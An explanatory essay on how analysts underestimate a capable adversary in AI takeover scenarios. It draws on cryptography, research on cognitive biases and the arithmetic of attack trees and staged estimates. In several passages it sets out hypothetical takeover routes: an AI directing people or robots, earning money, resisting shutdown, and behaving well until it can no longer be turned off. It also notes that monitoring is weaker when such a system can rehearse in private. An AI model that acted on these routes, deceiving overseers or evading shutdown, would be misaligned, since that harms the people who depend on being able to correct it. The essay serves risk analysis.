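# How to avoid underestimating a capable adversary when analysing AI takeover scenarios

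## What does it mean to underestimate an AI adversary?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against the will of the people responsible for controlling them. People disagree about whether this could happen, and much of the disagreement is about practical barriers. For example, a computer program has no hands, and it depends on electricity that people generate and machines that people can switch off. Someone underestimates an AI adversary when they assume such barriers would stop it without asking what a capable and determined opponent would do about them. People made this error long before AI, and the clearest example comes from cryptography, the craft of making messages unreadable to outsiders.

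### The amateur cipher

Cryptographers advise programmers not to invent their own ciphers. In *AI safety mindset*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes what tends to happen when a programmer ignores this advice. The programmer picks a secret string of characters as the key and combines it with the message one character at a time, using a simple operation called XOR and repeating the key when it runs out. The output looks like noise, and the programmer imagines an attacker opening the file, seeing this and giving up.

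A real attacker does not give up, and soon notices that the key repeats. If the key is eight characters long, every eighth character of the message was encrypted the same way. The attacker can sort the text into eight piles and count the most common symbols in each, much as one solves a newspaper cryptogram, without trying every possible key. Yudkowsky calls the programmer's mistake a failure of perspective-taking, and able people make it too. He quotes Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP and who, in college in the early 1970s, devised a scheme he thought no government agency could crack. Years later Zimmermann found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in codebreaking.

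Three terms describe what went wrong. An *obstacle* is a fact about the world that would stop a particular plan if the adversary did nothing about it. The noise is an obstacle to the plan "open the file and read it". A *workaround* is a way for the adversary to remove an obstacle, avoid it, wait it out or reach the same goal another way. An attacker can remove the noise by counting symbols, or might instead trick an employee into giving up the password, keep the file until computers are faster, or get the message after the recipient has decoded it. A *route* is one complete sequence of steps by which the adversary could reach its goal. The amateur considered only one route and stopped after finding an obstacle on it.

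In *Cryptographic Design Vulnerabilities*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) compared relying on a strong algorithm while neglecting everything around it to defending a house by planting "an immense stake in the ground" and hoping that the adversary runs into it. The stake is solid, but the defence fails because it rests on a wrong assumption about where the intruder will walk.

### The usual obstacles to an AI takeover

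The 2023 forum post *Stuxnet, not Skynet* observes that newcomers to the debate focus on the fact that computers have no arms or legs. This is the most common obstacle, and it does rule out any plan that requires an AI system to lift something itself, but other plans remain possible. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a future AI that has no body but can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer and give directions to people.

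Lack of money is a similar case. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky replies that AI systems with the skills of highly paid professionals could earn it. He is more cautious about the off switch. He grants that the possibility of shutdown would make things harder for AI systems bent on taking power, but he thinks a large population of them would probably find some way to protect themselves. He sketches several ways, each with its own obstacles. He also argues that rival AI systems would not keep one another in check if they cooperated against humans. Warning signs might not give people enough time to act either, because civil wars have them too, he points out, and people can still go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning.

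Dependence on human labour is probably the most substantial obstacle on the list. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running by mining ores, making chips and maintaining power plants. She thought it more likely than not that AI could do without any of them within ten years. Lee put the chance of that happening within twenty years at under 10%, and his median guess was fifty years. He gave the example of a mine in Chile where robots do 99% of the work but somebody still has to be there for the rest.

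If Lee is right, then for decades the obstacle will block every route on which the AI ends up without people. It does not block routes on which people keep working under AI direction, and a takeover as defined above requires power over humans, not their absence. Lee himself thought a society where workers take instructions through earpieces would be technically possible a decade or more before full automation, though he did not think people would put up with it. Cotra wants to track the number of human helpers an AI system would need because it changes which routes are open. If the system needed only a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced people might be enough, but if it needs tens of millions, it must somehow secure the cooperation of a whole economy.

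### One plan and every plan

Each of these obstacles supports a claim of the form "this plan fails". The conclusion people often draw is "the adversary fails", which is a claim about every plan the adversary could find. Let R stand for the set of routes that the adversary could discover and carry out. Then:

- "This plan fails" means that one particular route in R does not work.
- "The adversary fails" means that no route in R works.
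- "The adversary could succeed" means that at least one route in R works.

A single workable route refutes the second claim, so showing that one route is blocked isn't enough to establish it. Yudkowsky uses notation from mathematical logic to make a related point about design. A bridge builder has to solve a problem of the form "there exists a design that stands up", while a security engineer's problem has the form "there exists a design such that, for all attacks the opponent can think of, the attack fails". The added "for all" makes success harder to achieve and to recognise.

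An adversary differs from a random fault because it chooses how to attack. In *Security in the Real World*, Schneier contrasts safety engineering, which deals with random faults, with security, which must deal with someone who will make exactly the wrong thing fail at exactly the wrong time. An obstacle that blocks most routes to failure gives most of the protection one could want against random faults, but it may give very little against an adversary, which will look for the remaining routes.

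A sceptic can answer every route to takeover at once by arguing that they all pass through a common step and that this step is blocked. Sceptics don't need to list every route and refute them one at a time, which would be impossible. If every path to power required building a large army in secret, for instance, then showing that nobody can do this would settle the question. This is the strongest kind of obstacle argument, and it makes the disagreement more productive because both sides can then examine whether the step is really common to every route or only to the ones that came to mind first.

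Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, tells a story about an amateur who kept bringing a cipher to a professional. Each time, the professional broke it, and the amateur fixed only the flaw which that attack had used. Eventually the professional put three envelopes on the table, said that each held a different attack, and told the amateur to take one and not come back before discovering the other two. The amateur never returned.

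### What a failed search shows

If people look for a workable route to takeover and find none, that is evidence for the sceptic, but its strength depends on how well they searched. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, describes an untrained client who wanted his own encryption algorithm. Schneier's firm broke the first version in a day, the second in two days, and then the third. It could not break the fourth in the forty hours the contract paid for, and the client went away happy. Schneier thought he was worse off than before, because he now had a flawed product and a report that reassured him about it. By Schneier's account, the established ciphers of the time had undergone hundreds of thousands of hours of analysis.

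Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the dependence exact. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a workable route exists. Let d be the probability that the search would find such a route if there were one. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that a route exists is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p starts at 50%, a thorough search that finds nothing, with d at 90%, lowers the probability to about 9%. A casual search, with d at 10%, lowers it only to about 47%. An analyst who spends an afternoon on the question and finds nothing may therefore have reason to lower the probability by only about three percentage points.

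Schneier's best-known remark is about the case where d is close to zero. He wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create an algorithm that they themselves cannot break. The novelist Cory Doctorow later named this "Schneier's Law". In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier traces the idea back to Charles Babbage, who complained in 1864 that everyone with a moderate knowledge of codebreaking is convinced they can construct a cipher nobody else can solve. Schneier emphasises a slightly different point, that people who fail to break their own cipher then offer that failure as evidence that it is unbreakable.

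A designer's failure to find flaws in their own design is very poor evidence that it has none, because they have already repaired every flaw they could think of. Any flaw that remains is one they did not think of, and they have little chance of finding it by looking again with the same ideas. The same applies to someone who lists obstacles to an AI takeover and then checks whether they can see a way past them, because they would probably have left out any obstacle they had seen a way past.

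In *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, Schneier (2008) suggests that the designer lacks the security mindset, the habit of thinking about how to make things fail, whereas good engineers think about how to make them work. He recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card to fill in with an address so that the company could post some. His friend was surprised that one could get ants by mail, but Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to anybody whose address he wrote on the card. He suspects that this mindset is much harder to teach than technical knowledge, which is one reason to ask people who vouch for a system what they have broken before.

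### Whether it would, whether it could, and how likely it is

Arguments about AI takeover often mix three questions: whether an AI system would want to take power, whether it could if it tried, and how likely a takeover is overall. Lawfare's reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, separates the first two, treating the difficulty of giving AI the right goals as one open problem and whether a misaligned AI would succeed as another. Karnofsky's essay in Cold Takes isolates the second question by asking readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AI systems that band together to overthrow humanity. He then considers only what would happen next.

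Obstacles affect whether a takeover attempt would succeed, and therefore how likely a takeover is. The probability of a takeover is the probability of an attempt multiplied by the probability that an attempt would succeed. Someone can think that a determined AI would probably win and still think a takeover unlikely, because they expect no attempt. But the two factors are not independent, because an AI that expects to lose has a reason to wait. A long period without an attempt is therefore weaker evidence of good intentions than it looks.

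Showing that a takeover could happen also calls for a different kind of writing from estimating how likely it is. A commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* distinguishes forecasting from "exploratory engineering", in which a writer works out what would follow from assumptions that may never hold. An exploratory takeover scenario is meant to show that at least one route exists. It isn't a prediction, so it is a mistake either to object that its details are improbable or to quote it as a forecast. Even if a route exists, it is of no use to an adversary that cannot tell it apart from a dozen others that look equally good. Unlike a codebreaker, who can fail in private any number of times, an AI system may not get a second attempt if its first fails in public.

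### Capable, but not omnipotent

Everything so far depends on R, the set of routes open to the adversary, and R depends on what the adversary is like. If its powers are unlimited, some route will always work and the analysis is pointless. An analysis therefore needs an *adversary specification*, a written statement of the adversary's assumed goal, abilities, resources, knowledge, time and limits. The Cold Takes essay contains a fairly explicit one. Its AI systems have roughly human abilities and can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, a workforce equal to some 5–10% of the world's working-age population. A reader who finds the conclusion incredible can then identify which of these assumptions is too generous.

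*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) shows why it matters to write down what an analysis grants the adversary. No observation can prove a system secure, so the claim that it is insecure can't be refuted. Herley used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't disprove the claim that someone will eventually guess it. Formal security proofs avoid this problem by assuming what an attacker can and cannot do. If analysts wrongly assume that the attacker *cannot* do something, a successful attack will expose the error, but no event will expose the error if they wrongly assume that the attacker *can*. A specification that makes the adversary too strong can therefore survive indefinitely, which is how an analyst drifts into imagining an unbeatable opponent.

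Once the specification is written, the person who listed the obstacles should not search alone. Armies, intelligence services and companies have developed several ways of giving the job to others. A *red team* is a group assigned to think or act as the opponent, or to attack its own organisation's plan or judgement. A *wargame* is an exercise in which people make decisions for opposing sides, or in a simulated crisis, and then face the consequences. *Adversary emulation* tests a real system by reproducing the known behaviour of a particular kind of attacker.

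## Why do analysts stop at the first obstacle?

Even careful people may name an obstacle to AI takeover and consider the matter settled. Psychologists have described several habits of thought that lead to this kind of mistake. Some of their evidence comes from experiments with no opponent, on topics such as broken cars and family sizes. The rest comes from intelligence work and from games against opponents, and it bears more directly on AI.

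### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Fault Trees*. They gave college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to organise the things that could go wrong with a system. The full tree had six named branches: a weak battery, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused.

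Two other groups each saw a tree with three branches missing. One tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief, and the other lacked the battery, fuel system and other engine problems. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. A student who noticed what was missing should have counted those causes under "all other problems".

The students with the pruned tree raised their estimate for "all other problems" by much less than they should have. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report the figures for the tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches. Students with the full tree attributed 39% of failures to those three branches and 7.8% to "all other problems", so students with the pruned tree should have put "all other problems" at 46.8%. They only about doubled the 7.8%, and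 assigned roughly four-fifths of the missing probability to the three branches they could still see. In a second study, the researchers got the same result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail at all.

Someone who thinks of three routes to takeover and finds an obstacle on each is in much the same position as these students, and may agree that other routes exist but still give them far too little weight. A pessimist can make the same mistake by thinking of three ways to keep AI under control, finding a problem with each, and concluding that control is impossible.

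Expertise helps somewhat, though accounts differ on how much. The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. Richards Heuer, who wrote for the CIA's analysts, reports a larger benefit from expertise in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He says the mechanics raised "all other problems" by half as much as they should have, and people who weren't mechanics did much worse. A later study of the same bias, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, supports a middle position. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate than people who knew less, but they still didn't adjust fully. No one has comparable experience of AI takeovers, and experts in computer security or military planning know about only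 some of the routes to one.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the error. The missing causes might not come to mind, which psychologists call availability. People might be unsure where one category ends and the next begins, and so count an ignition fault under "other engine problems". Or they might trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, which would be fairly reasonable. Russo and Kolzow concluded that availability was the main problem and that ambiguous categories added to it. If so, reminding people that a list is incomplete will not help much. The students had already read such a reminder, and they needed to think of the missing causes themselves.

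The experiment compared the groups' answers with one another, not with repair records, so it shows that the answers were inconsistent but not that the students who saw the full tree were right.

Unlike a car, an adversary can also choose the failure that an analyst has overlooked, so the same oversight may do far more harm. On the other hand, people have a lifetime of practice at guessing what other people intend, and they may be better at imagining an opponent's moves than at listing the parts of an engine. The fault tree experiments are therefore good evidence that people overlook what a list omits, but their percentages do not carry over to judgments about AI.

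### How detail changes a probability

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a more general account of such results. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A person comparing a hypothesis H with its alternative A judges the probability of H to be

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)],

where s stands for support, meaning the strength of the evidence that the description brings to mind. A more detailed description usually brings more to mind. People therefore give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths. Tversky and Koehler call this *unpacking*. Unpacking the hypothesis raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. Fischhoff and colleagues had already seen something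 like this with their fault trees, where presenting one branch as two separate branches made it seem more important.

Some invented numbers show how this could work in an argument about AI. Suppose we ask a reader whether a determined AI system would find some way to take power or whether people would stop it. If the first description evokes a support of 2 and the second a support of 8, the reader will put the chance of takeover at 20%. A pessimist then replaces "some way" with a list: the system might win over officials, earn money and hire people, take control of robots, or do something else. If each of the four items evokes a support of 1.5, their total is 6 and the judged probability rises to 6/14, or 43%. A sceptic can reply by unpacking "people would stop it" into suspicious engineers, power cuts, police forces and rival AI systems. If that raises the support for the alternative from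 8 to 18, the probability falls to 25%.

Unpacking can correct a judgment by reminding people of routes they had forgotten, but it can also inflate it. Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples who have exactly that many children. Because the digit was arbitrary, people had no reason to take the question as a hint that the researchers thought that family size was especially common. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%, so some must have been too high. Someone who gives a small probability to each route on a long list of routes to takeover may make the same error and end up with a total well above what the evidence justifies.

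Slovic and colleagues warn that publicly discussing an unlikely hazard may have a similar effect, making it easier to imagine and so making it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. They give the example of scientists working on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms, who drew public attention to some remote and hypothetical dangers. The public praised them at first, but the scariest scenarios soon got the most publicity, and the scientists regretted raising the subject.

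These experiments may carry over more easily, though they are not about opponents either, because they are about how people respond to descriptions, and a takeover scenario is a description. A debate is badly unbalanced before anyone weighs the arguments if one side has forty pages of detail and the other has only the sentence "people would stop it". The same is true if a sceptic lists a dozen obstacles and the other side answers with a vague "somehow".

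Support theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them will add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. Someone who gives a takeover attempt a 20% chance of succeeding may not give it an 80% chance of failing, so both probabilities are worth asking for.

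### The first answer that seems good enough

Even an analyst who could think of other routes may not try to. Heuer believed that most intelligence analysts work by *satisficing*, which means accepting the first explanation that seems good enough instead of comparing all the plausible ones. They choose a likely hypothesis, gather evidence that fits it, and then briefly check the alternatives. He based this on his own experience and conversations with analysts, not on an experiment.

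He did borrow an experiment to show the problem with looking only for evidence that fits. The psychologist P. C. Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and Wason would tell them whether each set obeyed the rule. Someone who suspected "ascending even numbers" might propose 8, 10, 14, hear that it obeyed the rule, and become more confident. But the rule was any three ascending numbers, and they could discover their mistake only by proposing a set that broke the suspected rule, such as 3, 5, 9. Only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they thought they had the answer, and when another researcher repeated the experiment with 51 people, none were right the first time.

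Analysts can make the same mistake with the claim "AI cannot take over because it needs electricity". There is plenty of evidence that AI needs electricity, but it doesn't test the conclusion, because it is equally consistent with a takeover in which the power stations keep running. Analysts could test the conclusion properly by looking for a way an AI system could take over and keep its electricity supply. Similarly, a pessimist who believes that safety measures always fail can keep collecting failures, but would learn more by looking for a measure that should have failed and didn't.

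### Assuming that the opponent thinks alike

Intelligence analysts study thinking opponents, and one of their most common mistakes is *mirror-imaging*, which means assuming that the opponent sees, values and reasons as the analyst does. Heuer describes it as a way of filling gaps in knowledge, in which an analyst who doesn't know what a foreign government will do works out what the United States would do in its place.

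In 1977, American intelligence agencies saw what appeared to be a nuclear weapons test site in South Africa. Many officials, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because South Africa had no enemy against whom such a weapon would be useful. They may have judged correctly what Americans would want in South Africa's position, but the decision belonged to the South African government, which went on to build nuclear weapons. After the agencies failed to predict India's nuclear tests in 1998, Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the failure and blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

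Heuer accepted that analysts with no insight into the other side may have nothing better than mirror-imaging, but he thought they should then put little confidence in the result. He compared the difficulty of seeing things from the other side's perspective to chess, where players see their own options fairly well but find it much harder to see the board as their opponent does.

His cases are historical examples, so they do not show how often mirror-imaging misleads analysts. They are about opponents, though, and an AI system could differ from an American analyst far more than the Indian government did. Someone who imagines being shut inside a computer may picture a lonely prisoner who soon grows impatient. An AI system might wait for years without discomfort, or divide a job among thousands of copies of itself, so it might overcome an obstacle that would defeat the prisoner.

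Pessimists can mirror-image too. They may assume that an AI system has the motives of a human conqueror, such as ambition or resentment, when it might not. They may also overestimate how coherent it is. Heuer warned that people overestimate how far other countries are following a coherent, coordinated and rational plan.

### How many steps ahead people think

Knowing what an opponent wants is only part of the problem, because the opponent is also trying to anticipate the analyst. Economists have measured how far people follow this kind of reasoning, often with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone else picks at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If everyone else reasons this way and picks 33, the best guess is 22. Perfectly rational players who expected one another to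 be rational would continue this reasoning until they all picked zero. In experiments, the average is typically between 20 and 35.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, explain this by sorting players according to how many steps of reasoning they take. Step-0 players choose at random. Step-1 players assume that everyone else is at step 0, and they guess 33. Step-2 players assume that the others are a mixture of steps 0 and 1, and so on upwards. At every step, players believe that nobody else has thought as far as they have. The share of players who take k steps is

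f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ (the Greek letter tau) is the average number of steps. With τ at 1.5, about 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, and the remaining fifth or so take three or more. A step-2 player then believes that 40% of the others are at step 0 and 60% at step 1, expects an average of 40, and guesses about 27.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ, the average number of reasoning steps players take, separately for 60 games of several kinds. The median was 1.55 steps, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. In the guessing game, 20 chief executives averaged only 1.0 step, while portfolio managers averaged 2.8 and game theorists 3.7. Raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the number of steps in one version of the game. In some games, players also thought further ahead when asked to state what they expected others to do.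 People analysing an AI adversary could easily be asked to do the same.

Thinking only a step or two ahead isn't always a mistake. If the average guess is 30, the winning number is 20, and a player who reasons flawlessly down to zero will lose to people who expected less of their opponents. Assuming that nobody else thinks further ahead is dangerous, because the assumption fails as soon as a stronger player joins the game. Camerer and colleagues built into their model the idea that players make this assumption, but did not observe it directly. They justify it with other evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill, and with the finding that a version of the model in which players know about others at their own level fitted five data sets less well.

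A sceptic may reason that if an AI system misbehaves, people will turn it off. That holds for a system that has not anticipated this, but one that has would behave well until people can no longer turn it off. People who expect this deception would in turn put other controls in place before they need them. The sceptic stops too early by ignoring the system's response. A pessimist who ends the analysis at that response stops only one step later, and assumes that people will not adapt.

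Unlike real conflicts, the games have fixed rules and every player knows all the available moves, so nobody can win by doing something the organisers never thought of. The game experiments therefore measure how well people anticipate familiar moves, while the fault tree experiments measure how well people notice missing possibilities when there is no opponent. An analyst who underestimates an AI adversary can make both errors at once, and neither kind of experiment tests that combination. Studies that compare imagining an opponent with having somebody play the opponent come closer to testing it.

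### Stopping at a welcome answer

People also search less when they like what they have found. *People's motivations bias how they gather information* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019) reports that people stopped gathering evidence earlier when it supported the conclusion they wanted than when it supported one they hoped was false. Earlier research had found, for example, that patients are more likely to seek a second opinion after a grave diagnosis than after a reassuring one.

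This is *motivated stopping*. Its counterpart is motivated continuation, in which someone keeps looking because the best answer so far is unwelcome. In either case, a person can judge each piece of evidence fairly and still reach a biased conclusion by choosing when to stop. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich describes a related double standard: people ask whether the evidence *allows* them to believe what they want to believe, but ask whether it *compels* them to believe what they don't want to.

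Someone who would like AI to be safe may find one obstacle to takeover, feel relieved and stop. Someone who has spent years warning about AI, or who distrusts the companies building it, may stop just as quickly after finding an obstacle to safety. "Companies will race one another", "governments are too slow" and "the system could hide its intentions" are real difficulties for particular safety plans, but people can look for workarounds, such as agreeing on common rules or restricting what a system can do until they understand it better. A pessimist who never asks what capable, determined people would do about such problems is underestimating the human side.

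Analysts can also stop early because they want a clear answer, even if they don't mind which one. The review chapter *Motivated Thinking* distinguishes people who want a specific conclusion from people who want an accurate one or simply a clear one. An analyst with a deadline may be neutral about AI and still settle on the first obstacle because it lets them finish the report.

Research on motivated stopping describes how people end a search for evidence once it favours the conclusion they want, whether or not they have an opponent. The habit probably does more damage when they face a capable adversary, who will keep looking for a way past the obstacle. It can also be hard to notice, because an analyst who stopped at the first reassuring result may remember the search as thorough. An analyst who stops too early may still be right about AI. One way to check for the habit is to ask whether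 the analyst would have stopped at the same point if the evidence had been going the other way.

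## How should obstacles be combined into a probability?

An analyst who has resisted these habits may end up with a long list of obstacles and workarounds. To estimate how likely the adversary is to succeed, the analyst has to combine them into one probability, and a simple mistake can make it wrong by a factor of twenty. Most of the numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

### Four obstacles

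Suppose an AI system must get past four obstacles to take power, and has a 30% chance at each. If the chances are independent, meaning that success at one obstacle makes success at another no more likely, the system gets past all four with probability

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%.

People have something like this in mind when they say that a takeover would need too many things to go right. But the calculation allows the system only one way past each obstacle. Suppose it has three workarounds per obstacle, each with an independent 30% chance of success. The system fails at an obstacle only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343. It gets past each obstacle with probability 0.657, and past all four with probability 0.657⁴, or about 19%. An analyst who considered only one workaround per obstacle would underestimate the probability of getting past all four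 by a factor of 23, even if the estimate for each workaround considered was right.

An *attack tree*, which Bruce Schneier popularised in the late 1990s, makes such omissions easier to see. It is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. It looks much like the fault tree for the car that would not start, but its branches are actions somebody could choose. A point is marked AND if the attacker needs every branch below it, and OR if any one branch is enough. For example, an AI system that needs workers could hire people, operate robots *or* win over the managers of an existing company. To hire people, it would have to earn money *and* find people willing to take the job.

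If the chances are independent, the analyst can work up from the bottom of the tree. At an AND node, they multiply the branches' probabilities of success. At an OR node, they multiply the branches' probabilities of failure and subtract the result from 1, assuming that the attacker can try every branch.

The example above is an AND with four ORs beneath it. Its twelve workarounds, three under each OR, combine into 3⁴ = 81 complete routes, so someone who finds a flaw in each of three takeover stories has ruled out very little. But the routes share steps, so they are not independent, and treating them as if they were gives a probability of 48% instead of 19%.

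A tree also shows why the sceptic's best argument, that every route passes through a common step, matters. If one of the four obstacles has only one workaround, and that workaround has a 1% chance of success, the whole attempt has at most a 1% chance, however many ways there are past the other three.

### When one success makes another more likely

Assuming that the obstacles are independent is rarely safe. An AI system that outwits one group of defenders is probably good at outwitting people, so it is more likely to outwit the next group.

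Suppose the analyst doesn't know how capable the system is compared with its defenders. There is a 25% chance that it is strong and gets past any given obstacle 90% of the time, and a 75% chance that it is weak and does so only 10% of the time. Its average chance at each obstacle is still 30%, so an analyst who looks at the obstacles one by one will notice nothing unusual. But the chance of getting past all four is now

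0.25 × 0.9⁴ + 0.75 × 0.1⁴ = 0.164, or about 16%.

That is twenty times the original figure, without any extra workarounds.

Correlation between workarounds for the *same* obstacle has the opposite effect. If a system fails to persuade an official with one argument, it will probably fail with a similar one, so the second argument adds less than it seems to. In the extreme case, three workarounds are the same idea in different words, and the system has only one chance. The table applies the strong-or-weak assumption in different places.

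| Assumption | Gets past one obstacle | Gets past all four |
|---|---|---|
| One workaround per obstacle, all independent | 30% | 0.8% |
| Three per obstacle, all independent | 66% | 19% |
| Three per obstacle, with strength varying separately from obstacle to obstacle | 45% | 4% |
| One per obstacle, with the same strength at every obstacle | 30% | 16% |
| Three per obstacle, with the same strength at every obstacle | 45% | 25% |

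In the last row, nearly all of the 25% comes from the possibility that the system is strong. People who disagree about that row should discuss how capable the system is likely to be, because they would learn little by arguing over individual obstacles.

### When failure has a price

So far the system has been free to fail and try again, but a failed attempt might alert people, who could then shut it down. Suppose the system tries its three workarounds one after another, and people notice half of all failures and stop it. An attempt fails unnoticed with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the system gets past one obstacle with probability

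0.3 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.35² × 0.3 = 0.44.

With independent obstacles, the system's chance of getting past all four falls from 19% to about 4%. The chance is about 10% if people notice only a fifth of failures. If they notice every failure, it is back to 0.8%, because the system never gets to use its second or third workaround. Good monitoring can therefore reduce the chance as much as removing workarounds would, even if it never blocks one directly. But it helps much less if the system can rehearse in private.

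How much an adversary would lose by failing also affects whether it would try. A system that would lose as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding has no reason to attempt something with a 19% chance of success. If it expects people to replace it soon anyway, it has less to lose and might accept worse odds.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each. By the following March, Trump had got through four. On Silver's figures, Trump then had a 25% chance of getting through the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

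Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this case to describe how people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into stages. He identifies three mistakes:

- People multiply the wrong probabilities. The probability for each stage should assume that all the earlier stages have already happened. A candidate who has won the early contests is stronger than he looked beforehand.
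- They treat optional stages as necessary, or forget that there are several ways to complete one.
- They avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% will give any ten-stage event at most a 35% chance, and any twenty-stage event at most 12%.

Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

Trump's nomination doesn't prove that 2% was too low, since unlikely things sometimes happen. A later wiki article, *Multiple stage fallacy*, accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in August. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence of a mistake, because it shows how little the later stages in Silver's calculation depended on the earlier ones. The article also notes that Silver's last stage, a fight at the party convention, never happened because Trump had already won enough delegates.

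Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning in this way, which goes too far. For any four events A, B, C and D, it is always true that

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

A staged estimate is therefore sound if its conditional probabilities are. For example, the system that might be strong or weak has a 30% chance of overcoming the first obstacle. If it succeeds, it is probably strong, so its chance of overcoming the second rises to 70%. Its chances at the third and fourth, given success at every earlier obstacle, are 87% and 90%. Multiplying these four numbers gives 16%, the same answer as before.

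Those numbers are hard to estimate without knowing the answer in advance. An analyst considering the fourth obstacle has to imagine a system that has already defeated three sets of defenders, and assign a 90% probability to something that seemed 30% likely at the start. Yudkowsky suspects that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.

He also gave an example he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", Jeff Kaufman's estimate, in about thirty steps, of the chance that people frozen after death will ever be revived. Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, grants that people can misuse the method. Kaufman had already revised the estimate after discussing it with readers, removing steps that were very likely to succeed and most of the probability he had given to unlisted problems. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that the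 word "fallacy" lets critics dismiss a staged estimate without finding a mistake in it. One also quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that good forecasters can make the method work.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that people can make the opposite mistake, inflating a probability by listing many ways for something to happen. If a pessimist lists twenty independent routes to takeover and is unwilling to give any of them less than 5%, the combined probability is at least 64%. Unpacking, described in the previous section, makes this inflation worse.

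### Carlsmith's estimate

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contains what is probably the best-known staged estimate of AI risk. Carlsmith estimated the probability that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He used "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He split the scenario into stages and gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened.

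| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
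| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called his numbers unstable and subjective. When he tried low and high values for the stages, the totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Obstacles to takeover matter most at the fifth stage. Carlsmith thought it far from certain that AI systems seeking power would get it. Serious incidents might lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and people might contain even quite harmful failures. But he also thought a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage would be in a bad position, and he settled on 40%. Raising that figure to 100%, so that no obstacle held, would increase the overall probability only from 5% to 13%. Lowering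 it to 4% would reduce the overall probability to 0.5%. With his other numbers fixed, a good argument about obstacles could therefore lower the overall probability by a much larger factor than it could raise it.

The estimate is several years old, and many readers would now put the first two stages much higher. Setting both to 100% and keeping the later probabilities fixed gives about 10%, but keeping them fixed would repeat the first mistake on Yudkowsky's list. If powerful AI arrives early, people will have had less time to learn how to control it, so the later probabilities should probably rise too.

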